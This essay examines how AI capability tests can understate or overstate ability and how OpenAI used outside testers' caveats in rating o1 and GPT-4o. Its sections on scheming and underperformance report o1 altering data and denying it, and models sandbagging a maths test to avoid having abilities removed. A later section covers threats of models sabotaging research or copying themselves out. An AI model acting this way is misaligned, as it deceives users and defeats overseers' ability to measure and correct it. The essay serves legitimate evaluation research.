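Critics of scheming research worry that strong instructions make models look more dangerous than they are. Summerfield and colleagues, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was producing sentences, until a close study of the videos showed that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. A tester who orders a model to achieve its goal at all costs may likewise be prompting the behaviour they then report.

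In their harmless example, someone instructs a model to recommend one dessert and then tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between the two, nobody concludes that humanity is in danger. They argue that many scheming tests have the same structure with a more menacing story, and that a model that follows the stronger instruction may simply be obedient.

Apollo replies that it was testing ability. OpenAI's card notes that the strong wording in the example prompts is mainly meant to test ability, and warns that the scenarios don't necessarily represent typical use. According to TIME, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic.

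The reply holds for ability, because an order to win at all costs can't give a model a skill it lacks. But the critics are right about frequency, since o1's rate of data manipulation fell from 19% to 6% without the strong wording. Even the 6% figure doesn't measure how often o1 would manipulate data in everyday use, because Apollo still supplied the goal and built the conflict into the task. OpenAI's monitor read o1's reasoning on artificial chat prompts and found no case of o1 deceiving a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. Most of those prompts were a poor test of scheming, though, because they didn't set the model's goal against anyone else's.

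Obedience doesn't explain the denials very well. The published example prompt includes an instruction to pursue the goal but none to lie about past actions. The record of the action was also still in o1's context when it claimed not to know. Summerfield and colleagues would probably answer that o1 was playing a part, as an actor can play a gangster without being one. This is possible, but a model that hides altered data while playing a part still misleads its user.

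They also argue that a model that schemes only on instruction is far less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. That depends on who gives the instructions, because a developer can leave out the reckless wording but can't stop every customer from writing it.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told TIME that small changes to a prompt can shift such results, and that in his experience they are often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%. Lowering o1's 19% rate by 50% would give about 10%, and lowering it by 90% would give about 2%.

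Later work has separated the two questions more clearly. When Apollo Research ran its tests on newer models, it separately reported results with and without the strong wording. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) recommends more work on measuring models' tendency to scheme, and criticises existing experiments as too far removed from real conditions.

### Models that underperformed on purpose

One finding in Apollo's December paper affects every capability test. Apollo told models to do as well as they could on a simple maths test, but let them discover that a score above 50% would lead their developers to remove their mathematical abilities. TIME reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and o1 all scored significantly differently given this incentive to do badly. Sonnet scored 99% without it and 34% with it.

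Apollo had given the models a goal of advancing mathematical research, but Sonnet and Opus also underperformed without it. Apollo attributed this to the two models trying to remain helpful, an aim they had acquired in training. For this reason Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about scheming, treats these results as evidence of tendency as well as ability. TIME does not report that o1 underperformed without the goal, so the o1 result is mainly evidence of ability.

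A model that underperforms on purpose can do at least as well as its score, so the score is still a valid lower bound on its abilities. But the usual ways of raising a low score may not work. A better scaffold doesn't help a model that is choosing wrong answers, and extra attempts help little if it chooses them every time. A tester who finds a deliberately wrong calculation in a run will also probably attribute it to poor mathematics, which METR's guidelines would class as a real failure and leave in the score. Balesni and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a model with "very high risk" hacking abilities passes as "medium risk" because it underperforms on purpose.

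There is no sign that GPT-4o or o1 deliberately underperformed on the ordinary hacking and engineering tasks in their 2024 tests. Unlike Apollo's maths test, those tasks gave the models no explicit reason to do badly. But outside testers had little means of ruling out deliberate underperformance by o1. Balesni and colleagues suggest showing that a model is incapable of underperforming strategically, monitoring its reasoning for any intention to do so, or fine-tuning it on examples of good performance, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding its abilities. Apollo's maths result undercut any claim that o1 was incapable of it. Apollo had no access to the hidden reasoning it would have needed to monitor, and outside testers apparently did no fine-tuning. OpenAI could do both, so it was much better placed to check.

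## Why test scores can understate capability, and by how much

A model that gives wrong answers on purpose is an extreme case of an ordinary problem, which is that models fail tests for many reasons other than inability. The general argument that scores understate capability has four steps:

1. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task.
2. If it fails, the tester learns only that this model failed with this prompt, these tools and this budget.
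3. After release, other people will try other prompts, tools and budgets.
4. So anyone who concludes from the failures that the model can't do something dangerous is assuming that the testers tried at least as hard as any later user will.

The METR evaluator who replied to Mowshowitz about o1 also argued that one working prompt proves an ability exists, but proving it doesn't exist would mean trying every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many. The evaluator thought the assumption in step 4 was almost certainly false in practice, because so many more people work with a model after its release than before. Even now, METR needs at least one or two weeks for a routine measurement of one model, while users have months or years.

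But having many users doesn't guarantee that they will find much that testers missed. Most people never try to get the best out of a model on a hard task, and the most skilled and determined users matter most for safety. If a good team can find nearly everything a model can do in the first week, millions of later users will add little and the assumption is close enough to true, but if the team finds only a small part, the assumption is badly wrong. Finding out which is the case requires measuring how much later users discover that the team did not.

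### Giving testers an advantage

The evaluator's remedy was to give testers something that users won't have, such as a model that doesn't refuse or a small amount of fine-tuning. Suppose ordinary testers get a model to score 35% in two weeks, and users raise this to 45% over the following year. If testers who can also fine-tune the model reach 50% in their two weeks, their score works as an upper bound on what the public can do that year, even though the testers had far less time.

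This bound holds only if the testers' advantage is worth more than the users' extra time, which nobody can be sure of in advance. The advantage also has to address whatever is holding the model back. A version that doesn't refuse helps greatly in a biology test, where refusals hide knowledge, but it would have done little about o1's misuse of METR's tools. Fine-tuning o1 on those tools would have helped there. The bound also doesn't cover people who have the same advantage as the testers, such as OpenAI's own staff. The evaluator noted that a company has probably started using a model internally before these tests begin.

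OpenAI had used this method in its early biology tests, where it gave experts models that would not refuse. The evaluator said testers rarely get such a large advantage, for practical and economic reasons.

Evaluators can instead add a safety margin to the score, which takes less work. In its early 2024 example protocol, METR recommended a margin to allow for later improvements to the model by the developer or by outsiders, including anyone who stole its weights. METR then needed some idea of how large the margin should be.

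### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR (2024) published a study of how much a model's performance as an agent improves after its initial training on text. It built ten agents from different versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions. METR had not used these tasks to develop its agents, so it couldn't have tuned the agents to them.

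The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, solved 5% of the tasks in a basic agent. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30% in the same agent. That version solved 38% in METR's most elaborate agent, which had extra tools for browsing and editing files, generated eight possible actions at every step, and ran the one that a second model rated highest. METR had made the second model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

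OpenAI's training added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's work on scaffolds added eight points, which was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores had a margin of error of about six points. If those errors were independent, the true gain from METR's work could have been between zero and about 16 points, so the study doesn't show that such work is useless.

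An improvement is easier to judge when it is compared with the jump between two generations of model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* proposed a more exact measure, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's abilities dramatically once the developer has trained it competently as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It listed reasons its figures might be too high or too low. It had included some task families only after checking that an agent using GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task in them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune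 GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited interface, and it left many obvious techniques untried.

Two ready-made open-source agent scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's most basic one with the same model. So a poor scaffold can easily lower a score, even when a sophisticated one doesn't raise it much.

The condition about training is especially important for o1. The released GPT-4 could already use an agent's tools well enough that METR had little to fix. o1-preview reasoned well but struggled with tools, and a few days of work on its scaffold improved its results considerably. The GPT-4 study probably applies well to models that are already competent agents, but poorly to a new kind of model that isn't one yet.

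### What AIDE got out of o1-preview

One of the largest gains after release came from AIDE, a scaffold for machine-learning competitions. It has the model write a program, measures how well the program does on data set aside for checking, and then has the model try to improve on it. *AIDE* (2025) reports how o1-preview did with and without the scaffold on the easier part of MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past contests from the competition website Kaggle:

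| Share of contests | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the median human entry | 13.6% | 59.1% |
| Any medal | 7.6% | 36.4% |
| Gold medal | 6.1% | 21.2% |

The model's share of medals rose nearly fivefold without any change to the model. That is a much bigger effect than METR had found with GPT-4.

However, a model without a suitable scaffold is a weak baseline, so almost anything compared with it looks good. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues faced the same problem when they analyzed many scaffolds. They found that the choice of scaffold had a large effect on performance, but they had measured every scaffold against one standard design. They noted that many would have looked far more impressive against a baseline that couldn't call tools.

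A comparison between two working scaffolds is fairer. *AIDE* reports that o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold won medals in 16.9% of all the contests, nearly four times as many as OpenHands, a general-purpose agent. But *MLE-bench* (2024), the source of those results, compared the scaffolds using GPT-4o, so the nearly fourfold difference reflects both a better scaffold and a better model. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of contests, only about twice as many as OpenHands with the same model, and AIDE's developers had built it specifically for Kaggle.

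AIDE's advantage doesn't seem to depend on a sophisticated design either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested AIDE and two much simpler methods on ten contests, giving each method 24 hours and one graphics processor per contest. One simple method did at least as well as AIDE on six contests. The other, which produced many independent solutions and kept the best, did so on only two.

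If a simple loop can match AIDE, many users could have built something similar within days of the release, and a tester who hadn't would have badly underestimated the model on this kind of work. For someone who wants an upper bound, this makes the result more worrying than reassuring, even though it suggests that elaborate scaffolds add little.

Kaggle contests suit the method unusually well because the agent can score its own work repeatedly. Much AI research also allows this, including some of the tasks METR gave o1-preview. An agent trying to break into a guarded network or plan a biological experiment usually can't check its progress this way, so the gains on those tasks may be much smaller.

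### Time horizons for the 2024 models

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon as a measure of what agents can do, and applied it to models going back to 2019. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

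P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the formula gives a success rate of 50%.

| Model | METR's scaffold | 50% time horizon, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Simple agent | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Simple agent | 19 minutes |
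| o1-preview | Duet, an adapted scaffold | 22 minutes |
| o1 | Triframe, a later adapted scaffold | 39 minutes |

The figures for o1-preview and Sonnet come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data. Its figure for GPT-4o matches the one METR published.

The order matches the one METR found in 2024, so its quick rankings held up on a larger set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in such comparisons than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. Single estimates are very rough; the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from about 4 to 18 minutes.

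These results can't show how much METR missed in 2024, because METR ran the o1 models in the same kind of scaffolds as before. If those scaffolds left some of o1's ability unused in 2024, they probably did so again in 2025.

In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates with 228 tasks and moved its tests to Inspect, a software platform developed by the UK institute. GPT-4o's horizon fell to 5 or 6 minutes, only partly because of the new tasks. When METR reran GPT-4o on the old tasks, the move to Inspect alone cut its horizon by about a third, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, though nobody had meant the move to affect performance. The model scored significantly lower on Inspect, and METR concluded that it was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold and prompts.

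METR also ran o1-preview on the new tasks, just before OpenAI withdrew the model. Outsiders can therefore no longer find out how much more it could have done. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less, so it changes little here.

### Why two hours and 39 minutes can both be right

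In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 had performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Three months later, METR gave it a time horizon of 39 minutes. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not reflect a decline in the model or a change in METR's view.

The older figure came from matching o1's average score to that of people working under a time limit, who failed many of the tasks. A time horizon is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time, and METR normally sets a task's length by timing only the people who succeeded.

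Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for METR's human testers in the same way as for the models and got only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. Still, if people with eight hours can have a horizon of an hour and a half, a model that matches people with two hours can easily have one of 39 minutes.

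A horizon of 39 minutes doesn't mean that o1 failed at everything longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time was usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio for o1 was five, then β is about 0.86 and the curve gives these success rates:

| Time a person needs | o1's estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% |
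| 39 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 28% |
| 8 hours | 10% |

These figures are averages over many tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone worried about a particular dangerous task can't learn from the horizon which of these groups it belongs to.

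### The case that the gap was modest

The METR evaluator who credited AIDE with substantial improvements to o1-preview's coding also wrote that METR had seen no groundbreaking advances from better scaffolds. METR's later experiments support this. In February, METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to find out whether the companies' coding agents got more out of their models.

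METR found no evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 performed better in Claude Code and Codex than in the simpler agents it compared them with. Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon in Claude Code as in METR's simple agent. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex, which beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed.

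METR first developed the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview. If it could still perform about as well as the companies' products more than a year later, METR's work in 2024 may well have achieved most of the improvement a scaffold could provide.

The comparison is weaker evidence about o1-preview than it looks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of effort into training models as agents, so they needed much less help from a scaffold than o1-preview did. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a human user who checks in from time to time, and METR's tests have no such user. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more work, with no user there to reply. METR thought small prompt changes might moderately improve both products' results.

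There are also signs that METR's adapted scaffold left some of o1's ability unused. Kwa and colleagues read 32 of o1's failed runs and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | o1 runs |
|---|---|
| Gave up early, or submitted an answer without checking it | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 6 |
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

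Half of the failures were of the first kind, and many such failures count as spurious under METR's guidelines. This is roughly consistent with METR's earlier estimate that about 70% of o1's failures were probably fixable. But Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 was failing on harder tasks than older models had. A model may give up early because the task is too hard for it, in which case prompting it to continue would prolong the attempt without making it succeed.

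The size of the gap seems to depend mostly on the kind of task and on how well the model already works as an agent. METR's extra work on GPT-4 added eight points, and the UK institute's two weeks of work on a later model added nearly ten points on hacking tasks. Both models could already use tools. o1-preview's share of medals rose by 29 points on the easier Kaggle contests, where it could check its own progress. A ten-point margin would have been about right in the first two cases and far too small in the third.

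### How scores can be too high

Some errors make scores overstate capability instead, such as wrongly treating failures as spurious, although that error didn't inflate METR's two-hour figure for o1.

A model may also have seen a public task, or its solution, during training. This could have happened with Cybench, LAB-Bench and some of the UK institute's hacking challenges. METR checked its own suite for this in March 2026. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out usually changed a model's time horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards.

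The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research tasks that involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at, so METR suspected that the drop came from having so few long tasks. That is probably right, but the case also shows how hard it is to tell memorised answers from real skill using scores.

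Taking the best of several attempts can make a weaker model look like a stronger one. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o with AIDE won a medal in at least one of six attempts in 17.0% of contests, while o1-preview won one in 16.9% with a single attempt. The 17.0% figure is a fair measure of GPT-4o's capability only if the user can run six attempts and tell which one is best.

Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues gave o1, GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet six real jobs from one of METR's own code repositories and had the code's maintainers grade the results. o1 did well on two and scored zero on the other four. One of the four was to write simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer about five minutes.

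Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the jobs both attempted. METR's task lengths mostly come from outsiders like these, who don't know the code. If the same ratio held more widely, o1's 39-minute time horizon would correspond to two to eight minutes of work by someone who knew the code. Six jobs from one repository are too few for an exact conversion, but anyone who reads a time horizon as a measure of experienced employees' work is likely to overestimate the model.

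The type of task matters even more. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. A model's time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it could carry out a plan that requires clicking through unfamiliar websites.

Errors in the estimated task lengths can also inflate time horizons. People's times vary so much that METR expects only 80% of individual attempts to fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are the most likely to be overestimated, which mainly inflates the horizons of the strongest recent models. The effect on GPT-4o and o1 is smaller because they failed most of those tasks.

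## How OpenAI used the testers' caveats in its risk ratings

OpenAI had to turn uncertain scores like these into a risk rating for each model. It gave o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 the same ratings in 2024, and GPT-4o a slightly lower set:

| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview and o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Borderline Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | Medium | Medium |
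| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Low |
| Overall | Medium | Medium | Medium |

All four models were therefore within the Medium limit for release. OpenAI included many of the testers' warnings in its system cards but described no case in which a warning changed a rating.

### Which warnings reached the cards

| Tester and model | Main warning | Treatment in OpenAI's card |
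|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4o | Simple agent, little elicitation | Left to METR's own report |
| Apollo, GPT-4o and o1-preview | Basic agents, modest elicitation | Given in the notes to a table |
| METR, o1-preview | No upper bound; results probably too low | Given with METR's reasons |
| Apollo, o1-preview and o1 | Tests not designed to settle the risk of catastrophe | Given in the main text |
| METR, o1 | Not a good upper bound; about 70% of failures probably spurious | Given with METR's reasons |
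| US AISI and UK AISI, o1 | Tool-calling faults; no assessment of the ceiling in hacking | Left out |

OpenAI was most open about the o1 models. In September, it disclosed more than METR's own one-sentence summary, which mentions the missing upper bound but not METR's belief that its results were too low. OpenAI disclosed much less in the GPT-4o card. It reported that METR had found no significant increase over GPT-4, but readers had to open METR's report to learn how hard METR had tried. For o1, readers couldn't consult METR's full report at first because it came out eight weeks after the card.

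The largest omission is the findings of the two government institutes. OpenAI mentions in one sentence that they had tested a version of o1 and that their evaluations are "not included in this report". OpenAI already had the findings, which the institutes published on 18 December. The next day it added a new section to the web version of the card but did not change that sentence. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the institutes wanting to publish first. Still, anyone who read the card at launch saw a Low rating for cybersecurity without learning that UK AISI had been unable to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in that field.

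### From test results to a rating

OpenAI describes the route to a rating in the same way for all the o1 models:

1. Its Preparedness team runs tests that it calls indicators, and maps the result of each to a possible risk level.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the levels they imply. If a result has reached a threshold, or seems to be approaching one, the group analyses the data further.
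3. The group decides on a level for each category.

OpenAI's system cards don't include numerical thresholds for hacking or autonomy, so outsiders can't tell how close a model came to one. In September, OpenAI reported that a near-final o1-preview solved 28.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the final version solved 41.4%. It said the difference did not change the rating. That may well have been right, but the 13-point rise is larger than the one METR got from extra scaffold work on GPT-4, and OpenAI didn't explain how large a rise would have mattered.

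The indicators for autonomy were OpenAI's own tests, which covered machine-learning interview questions, software problems, Kaggle contests, and tasks such as renting a graphics processor online. The indicators did not include METR's results. METR had found that o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. OpenAI rated o1's autonomy Low in the same document without discussing that finding.

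The two results are compatible. OpenAI was looking for signs that o1 could copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources, and o1 failed all the main tasks in its resource-acquisition test. As with GPT-4o, the few runs that passed the automated grader left out major parts of the work. However, OpenAI's elicitation was also limited. The tested o1 didn't support tools for running code or editing files, so OpenAI used a ready-made open-source scaffold for the software problems. o1 solved 40.9% of them, and OpenAI thought, as METR's report would suggest, that a better scaffold, more computing power or fine-tuning would probably raise that figure.

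Outside testers supplied some of the evidence behind the ratings. OpenAI ran a few of METR's machine-learning tasks in its autonomy tests of GPT-4o. For o1, experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried to get help with novel chemical and biological weapons and judged the answers against the framework's levels. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons did the same in 42 conversations. They rated four of these High, but further reviewers lowered all four.

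These experts worked within a test that OpenAI had designed, whereas METR, Apollo and the institutes reported findings of their own. It's unclear how much those findings affected OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI thanks its outside testers, including METR and Apollo, for informing its risk assessments. It also says that outside red teamers and its own tests helped identify the Medium risks. But METR and Apollo did not test persuasion or biological weapons, which produced those Medium ratings. Their warnings were about autonomy and scheming, and OpenAI doesn't mention them where it explains the Low rating for autonomy.

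### OpenAI's lower bound on its own results

By December, OpenAI was applying the testers' warning to its own risk tests. The o1 card calls them a lower bound, for much the same reasons that METR had given. OpenAI also reasons that people who use a model for weeks or months may be affected in ways that a short study can't detect, and that some kinds of task are hard to grade at all.

The September card has no such section. OpenAI came closest when it said that better prompts, more computing or fine-tuning could probably raise the o1 models' scores on software problems. It reported METR's doubts about METR's tests but did not apply them to its own.

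OpenAI drew a more surprising conclusion from the lower bound, which was that because tests can't reveal everything, it is important to release models gradually and monitor how people use them. This is a reasonable way to handle harms that build up slowly and that OpenAI can reverse. If users found a way to make o1 write much more persuasive propaganda than it did in tests, OpenAI could notice the pattern, block the requests and retrain the model, because it runs o1 on its own servers. Monitoring helps much less if the first serious misuse does the damage, or if someone steals the weights.

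OpenAI also took precautions. It tested versions of o1 without safety training to find the "worst known case", and its Safety Advisory Group left each rating unchanged after mitigation "to err on the side of caution".

Under the second precaution, OpenAI gave o1 no credit for its safeguards in the overall ratings. This allows for the safeguards failing, but not for abilities that the tests missed. If OpenAI wrongly rated a model Low for hacking before mitigation, the model would still be rated Low afterwards.

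A wrong Low rating could also have weakened the safeguards. Because OpenAI rated weapons and persuasion Medium, it added refusals for biological and political requests and increased its monitoring in both categories. It had no similar reason to do more about hacking or autonomy, which it rated Low. Even the strengthened safeguards were imperfect. On StrongReject, a test of published methods for getting around refusals, o1 scored 0.72 out of 1 against the most effective tenth of methods for each request, down from 0.84 for o1-preview.

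### Which version of o1 the ratings describe

In a section added to the web card on 19 December, OpenAI explains that it ran its refusal and jailbreak tests on the o1 it released on 5 December, but its Preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint. The later version was better at following instructions and required formats. OpenAI called these improvements incremental and decided that the earlier risk results still applied. The card doesn't cover another improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December.

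Following formats better can help an agent much more than a chatbot. Trouble with tools had held o1 back in the tests by METR and the institutes, and OpenAI attributed much of o1's lag behind o1-preview in hacking to weaker instruction-following. So the released o1 had probably improved in ways that would raise its scores as an agent, but OpenAI published no new risk scores measuring the gain.

A few days earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz had complained that the card was not about the o1 that people could use. Before publishing, he had asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and received no substantive answer. OpenAI's addition confirms his complaint about the risk ratings, but he was wrong about the refusal tests.

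Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and who acknowledged that the released o1 was better than the tested version. Roon explained that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to measure exactly how capable it is. That is a fair reason not to worry about a few points on a benchmark, but it makes elicitation more important than it would be for advertising a model, because a score that is too low could lead a company to certify a dangerous model as harmless.

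### The case for an upper bound

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that its results were a lower bound, but his main criticism was that a decision about safety needs an upper bound. He suspected that OpenAI's tests of hacking and autonomy had the same spurious failures that METR had found, and that o1 might belong at Medium in one or both categories. He would have been surprised if it belonged at High. He worried more that a later model could reach High while the same mistakes made it appear to be Medium.

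A Medium rating for hacking or autonomy would not have stopped the release of o1, because the model was already Medium overall. The release would have been blocked only if the correct rating in either category was High, two levels above OpenAI's Low. A High rating for autonomy required novel machine-learning research. Nothing that METR or the institutes saw in 2024 suggests that o1 was close to this, and its later failures on fairly simple jobs in METR's own code make it very unlikely that it was. OpenAI's Low rating for autonomy may have been wrong, but as far as autonomy is concerned, its decision to release o1 was probably right. The card does not make this argument, though OpenAI could have done so by estimating how much o1's performance might improve with better elicitation and comparing the result with the High threshold.

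The margin was smaller for biology, where o1 was one level below High. Under the 2023 framework, a model would reach High if, for example, it enabled people with only basic training in a relevant field to create a biological threat. OpenAI judged that the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but could not enable non-experts, who would lack the necessary hands-on laboratory skills. The need for these skills supports an upper bound better than a low score does, because better prompting cannot supply them.

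But a model can make up for some of a beginner's inexperience, and measuring how much requires an experiment. Outside scientists who tested the o1 models in September reported that the models were significantly better than existing ones at explaining laboratory protocols in enough detail for novices. OpenAI put this finding in an appendix. Its biology study of GPT-4o had compared novices with and without the model's help on written questions, whereas the biology tests it lists for the o1 models used experts and sets of questions. None of the four outside testers published results that could show how much the o1 models help novices.

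### What testing before release can't cover

METR drew a broader conclusion than Mowshowitz did. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that testing a model's capabilities shortly before release is not enough by itself, however good the tests are. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or a misaligned model could sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or recruit human supporters. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent any of this. METR pointed out that governments require strong security for research on dangerous pathogens and the development of nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results.

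OpenAI tested its models during training, and its 2024 framework barred further development of a model rated Critical after mitigation. But outside evaluators had no comparable view of the earlier stages of development, and their published reports described the models around the time of release.

In a February 2025 post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR said its tentative view of GPT-4.5's risks came primarily from its general understanding of what current models could and couldn't do, rather than from its own tests. The test results were consistent with that view, but METR did not think they were enough to rule out every large-scale risk, even together with results that OpenAI had shared.

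OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. The new version keeps only the High and Critical levels and no longer tracks persuasion. Its rules on elicitation are more specific than the old framework's, which called for the best known techniques. OpenAI should now test a model at its strongest settings, with the best available scaffolds and in a version that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, because attackers could fine-tune the model too. Under the new framework, the result of any single round of elicitation is a lower bound, and OpenAI should take the uncertainty into account, though there is no set margin for doing so. The framework also covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, which partly answers METR's objection.

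The rules on outside testing are much weaker. OpenAI commits to having third parties test a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The framework does not guarantee testers a minimum number of days or access to tool formats or training details, so OpenAI could give a tester the same limited access METR had in 2024 and still comply.

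OpenAI has since taken precautions despite uncertainty at least once. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High for biology and applied the stronger safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had similarly lacked such evidence for o1, which it rated Medium.
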